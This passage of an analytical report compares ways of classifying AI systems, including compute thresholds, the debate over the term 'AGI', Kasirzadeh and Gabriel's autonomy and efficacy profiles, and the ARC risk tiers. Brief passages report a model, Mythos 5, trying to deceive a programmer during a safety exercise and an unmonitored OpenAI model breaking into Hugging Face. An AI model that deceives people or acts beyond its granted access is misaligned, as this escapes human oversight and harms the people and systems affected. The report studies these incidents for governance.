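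Compute seems much better suited to deciding which models deserve a closer look than to deciding which ones may exist. Mistakes under the EU's version are fairly easy to correct, because a developer can contest its model's classification and the Commission can add a smaller model. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, a mistake would stop a harmless project until a government department was staffed.

Neither use of compute helps with small models that are dangerous in one field. The drug-discovery model ran on the company's own server, and no plausible threshold would have covered it. Lower thresholds for particular fields can cover some of the larger specialised models. Gipiškis and colleagues mention President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an alternative to the EU's scheme. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23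 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 was trained with about 20 times that lower figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

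## Whether the labels help or mislead

An assessor can label a product narrow or general from a one-page description, long before anyone tests it. This makes the labels popular, and critics dislike them for much the same reason. Most of the argument is about "AGI", because companies have promised to build it and others fear they will succeed.

### What the labels are good for

Suppose a hospital group has 200 AI products and one small safety team. If 185 of the products each do one job, the team can test each one against its intended purpose. For the other 15, which are assistants, the team has to restrict their use, look for particular dangers or monitor what people do with them. The label helps the team choose a method for each product, but it doesn't show which product is the most dangerous.

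Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use an agent's range of tasks in a similar way. They think it helps regulators decide whether a rule should cover one field or many, because a general agent can carry a problem from one field into another or misbehave in a setting nobody planned for.

The label "general-purpose" is also a fair warning that testing every use of a model is no longer practical. Legislators can guess from it that a rule for medical devices won't cover everything the model does.

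In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that "AGI" used to be a useful term. When AI systems could only read postcodes, spot card fraud or filter spam, it pointed towards something far more capable, and nobody needed to know exactly what. She compares it to a cloud, which has a clear enough shape from a distance. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, since they meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so two people who use the word may now mean very different things.

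### Reading too much into a label

The harm a narrow system causes may not stay within its domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel somewhat underestimate this risk. They accept that highly specialised agents can be a serious problem in their own domain, but think them "unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors". That is true of a Go program but much less convincing for a tool that designs viruses.

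People can also treat AGI's absence as a reason to wait. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that under definitions based on paid work, a firm that wants to avoid regulation can stress how much work machines still can't do, while telling investors that machines will soon do it. He doesn't infer anyone's motives from this.

The scheme in "Levels of AGI" could encourage the same delay even without a commercial motive. Morris and colleagues list misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues something its makers didn't intend, among the risks that fully autonomous agents introduce. They expect such agents only at the top two of their five levels of AGI, which start at the 99th percentile. But Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real programmer in July 2026, when the best models still failed most of the professional projects in tests, so waiting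 for the 99th percentile before preparing for deception would have been too late.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows what can happen when people treat a gradual change as a single event. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, which gave the lawyers little to measure. A later agreement reportedly used a profit test of about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

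In April 2026, after nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft, two companies with plenty of money and lawyers, replaced the arrival of AGI in their agreement with fixed dates. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI gives predictability as a reason for the new terms, but the companies may have had other commercial reasons.

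Definitions also change as machines improve. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Later tests involved other tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a more recent case. After systems beat the first version with large amounts of computing, the organisers wrote a harder one. Aguilera Briones notes that they did this openly and applied it only to future results, but scores on the two versions still can't be compared directly. Chollet, who created the puzzles, expects the tests to keep changing. He thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can write a task that is easy for people and impossible for AI. That seems fair because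 he announced the rule beforehand, whereas a critic who picks a new requirement only after a machine meets the old one has a much weaker case.

### AGI as a research goal

The most thorough attack on AGI as an aim comes from Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

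- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that can't fail.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, luck or fashion decides which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off hard decisions.
- The people affected, and experts from other fields, have little say.

The fifth trap, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt", matters most for safety. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and success on tasks unlike those in training. A developer who promises generality without choosing among these meanings hasn't decided what the system is for. Engineers normally test a product under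 its standard operating conditions. A product for "any environment" has no standard conditions, so someone else, often a customer who knows less about the model, has to work them out.

They recommend specific goals, many goals instead of one, and a wider group of people to choose them. They consider the objection that researchers should simply define AGI better, and accept that "Levels of AGI" avoids some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they argue that people value AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for a better definition to fix.

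This is a good argument against organising a whole field around AGI. It is weaker against using a breadth label to sort products, because the hospital's safety team isn't trying to unite a field. It also doesn't show that companies would build safer systems if they stopped using the word, since OpenAI could drop "AGI" from its charter and still train the same models.

### AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using the term AGI to make predictions. Nobody could doubt that the atomic bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to be slower, so they think a company's announcement that it has built AGI would have no implications for businesses, governments or safety.

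Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that inventions spread slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change how most people worked, because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. Their safety argument rests on the difference between capability, which is how well a system solves set tasks, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system by choosing its tools and permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a capability level beyond which humanity can't stay in control, and they expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision.

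When Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay in May 2025, the Microsoft clause was still in force, so a declaration of AGI would have had large consequences for one business. But those consequences would have come from the contract, not from anything the system could do, and the companies removed the clause eleven months later. On the whole, the episode still supports the essay's argument.

The distinction between capability and power also holds up well. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Mythos 5 could reach a real programmer only because the testers had left the internet connected. The confidence in supervision looks less justified. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although it had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an incident. People can control a system's power only if they know what it can do with the access it has, and OpenAI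 had underestimated what its model could do.

Morris and colleagues still find "AGI" useful because people attach goals, forecasts and fears to it. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that a single endpoint is a poor guide, and they propose levels instead, like the levels of driving automation that regulators use.

Toner would rather name the specific change that matters. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that could supply its own energy and chips without human help. These are vague too, and OpenAI and Anthropic already set different thresholds for automated research. Still, each company can design a test for its own version, and readers can see what the milestone is supposed to change. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that improves itself, which they note could come well before or well after AGI.

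### Four scales in place of one label

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, of Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, offer the most developed replacement for a single label. They give each AI agent a profile with separate grades for autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings). The table gives shortened versions of their definitions for three of these scales.

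| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs a person for critical decisions | Splits a goal into parts | Several domains that need different abilities |
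| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many parts | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy combines two judgements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set the grades out in a grid, and a simple formula reproduces it:

E = impact + environment − 1

- Impact is 1 if the agent's effects are constrained, 2 if they are substantial and lasting, and 3 if it can reshape its surroundings.
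- Environment is 1 for a simulation, 2 if the agent affects the real world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects itself.

An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment.

The first four rows below are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own results. The last row is this report's reading of how their definitions apply to a leading agent of late 2026.

| System | Generality | Efficacy | Autonomy | Goal complexity |
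|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | E.1 | A.3 | GC.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | E.2 | A.2 | GC.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | E.3 | A.3 | GC.4 |
| Waymo car | G.2 | E.4 | A.4 | GC.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with a browser and code | G.4 | E.4 | A.4 | GC.4 |

AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can affect only a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it can influence people but can't act online. Claude is as general as ChatGPT-3.5 but gets three higher grades because its tools let it operate a computer and carry out longer plans. The Waymo car only drives, but it does so on real streets, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

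ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above the Waymo car in generality but two grades below it in efficacy. The car is the only one of the original four systems that could hit a pedestrian, yet a regulator who inspected the most general systems first would inspect it third.

The grades for GPT-6.2 Astra are debatable. It gets A.4 because it can complete a whole computer task by itself while OpenAI's monitors watch for problems. G.4 fits if "successfully" means about as well as an ordinary adult. G.3 would be fairer if it means as well as Epoch AI's staff, a standard the model didn't meet on any of their tasks.

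Its efficacy is the hardest to grade, because the scheme has no category for actions on live computer systems. An agent that deletes a company's customer records isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out the deletion and doesn't touch a physical object. The grade is E.4 if such changes count as equivalent to physical ones, since they can be just as lasting, and E.3 if they count as acting through people. This is a serious gap for office agents, which do most of their work on live systems.

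### How well the profiles hold up

Two careful assessors could disagree by more than one grade even about AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say AlphaGo has complete mastery of its domain, which could count as the highest impact and earn it an E.3, the same grade as Claude with tools. They chose the lowest impact because AlphaGo can't change the rules of Go. ChatGPT-3.5's GC.3 is also awkward, since that grade requires splitting a complex goal into parts, and they say ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do so when goals are complex enough. They call the efficacy grid a rough guide and say all four scales still need proper measurements.

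The formula gives a step in impact the same weight as a step in environment, so total control of a simulation gets the same grade as a slight effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that efficacy rises sharply when hundreds of millions of people use an agent, but the formula leaves out the number of users, so ChatGPT-3.5's grade of E.2 doesn't reflect how many people used it.

The scales also interact, so a total score is misleading. A fully autonomous agent can do little damage in a sealed simulation, and so can a powerful agent that needs approval for every step, as long as someone reviews the requests. The worrying combination is high autonomy with high efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel oppose full autonomy unless the agent's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and its goals reliably match the intended ones.

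Adding a tool can change several grades at once. Without its browser and code, GPT-6.2 Astra would drop to about A.2 and E.2 with the same weights. Better memory would let it pursue more complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend regular reassessment for each deployment. The assessor also has to grade what the agent can actually reach. A profile based on the institute's plan would have wrongly put Mythos 5 in a simulated network, when it had an open internet connection.

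A larger problem is that the profile measures agency, which isn't the only source of danger. The 2022 drug-discovery model would probably get A.1, E.2, GC.1 and G.2, which would make it look about as harmless as AlphaGo, though it proposed 40,000 potential poisons. An assessor would still need to ask separately what someone could do with the output.

Other schemes use different scales. *Defining AI Agents* uses five: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents inside organisations on twelve, including whether people can undo the agent's actions, how sensitive its data is and how many people a failure would affect. Neither scheme scores generality. Autonomy is the only scale that both name in common with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

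The ARC framework also uses its scores to assign each agent to one of three risk tiers. Each of the twelve scales runs from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so low scores on the other scales can't offset it. As a result, many agents may end up in that tier. If each scale independently had a 10% chance of a 3, about 72% of agents would be there. An assistant that remembers a user's shopping lists for years would be placed there because of its long-term memory alone.

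Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average score never separates low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, although they say it does. Any score above 1 makes an agent at least medium-risk. This simplifies the framework, since an assessor can ignore the average and look for the highest score. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Liu and colleagues want a new assessment whenever an agent's abilities, tools or setting change.

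### Autonomy and risk in "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale describes how people and an AI divide the work.

| Level | Division of work | Example | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Search engine | Lost skills, disrupted industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Too much trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
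| 3: Collaborator | Both share the work equally | Chess training | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and a person guides it or does parts | Scientific discovery | Mass job losses, society-wide ennui |
| 5: Agent | The AI acts alone | Autonomous personal assistant | Misalignment, concentration of power |

More capable AI systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can choose a lower level. For example, someone learning to drive may need an ordinary car even when good self-driving cars are on sale. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people decide how much power a system gets.

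The scale is less reliable as a guide to when different risks will appear. Morris and colleagues suggest that dangers from narrow systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, come mostly from human actions such as misuse. But the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street was a narrow system, and nobody was misusing it. They also give protein folding as an example of scientific discovery at Level 4, but AlphaFold predicts the structure of whatever protein a scientist gives it, which looks more like a consultant's job.

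Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system gains skills may matter, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Two systems at the same overall level could therefore carry very different risks. That is a reason to publish a system's full capability profile, and they recommend that developers include one in the documents released with a model.

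### Checking a claim that AGI has arrived

Better profiles won't stop companies from announcing AGI. Aguilera Briones has designed a procedure for checking whether a definition is good enough to settle such a claim. It asks five questions:

- Could competent people agree on the result of a test?
- Does the definition require breadth, over a range fixed in advance or on unfamiliar tasks?
- Does it state whether the system must act by itself?
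- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Will the same rule mean the same thing next year?

| Basis of the definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability ("Levels of AGI") | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
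| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He then tried the procedure on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support the claim only under the weakest definition in the table. The phrase "well-educated adult" comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who require that standard across all ten abilities, but here the speaker chooses the tasks.

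The procedure is useful for exposing that kind of switch, but it can't establish which definition is best. The last two definitions have identical scores but measure different things, so applying them to the same model could give opposite results. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, scored them and ran the test himself, and he says other people need to repeat the scoring. His conclusion about the systems of 2025 doesn't apply to those of late 2026.

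A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't convert the answers into a score, because a company can profit from a true claim. The expert panel in the Microsoft contract would have improved the answer on certification, since OpenAI could no longer have certified the verdict alone.

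Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman gave no definition with their September 2026 claims, so the five questions cannot be applied to those claims. The audit can still include the fact that Huang's company sells the chips and Brockman's company built the model.
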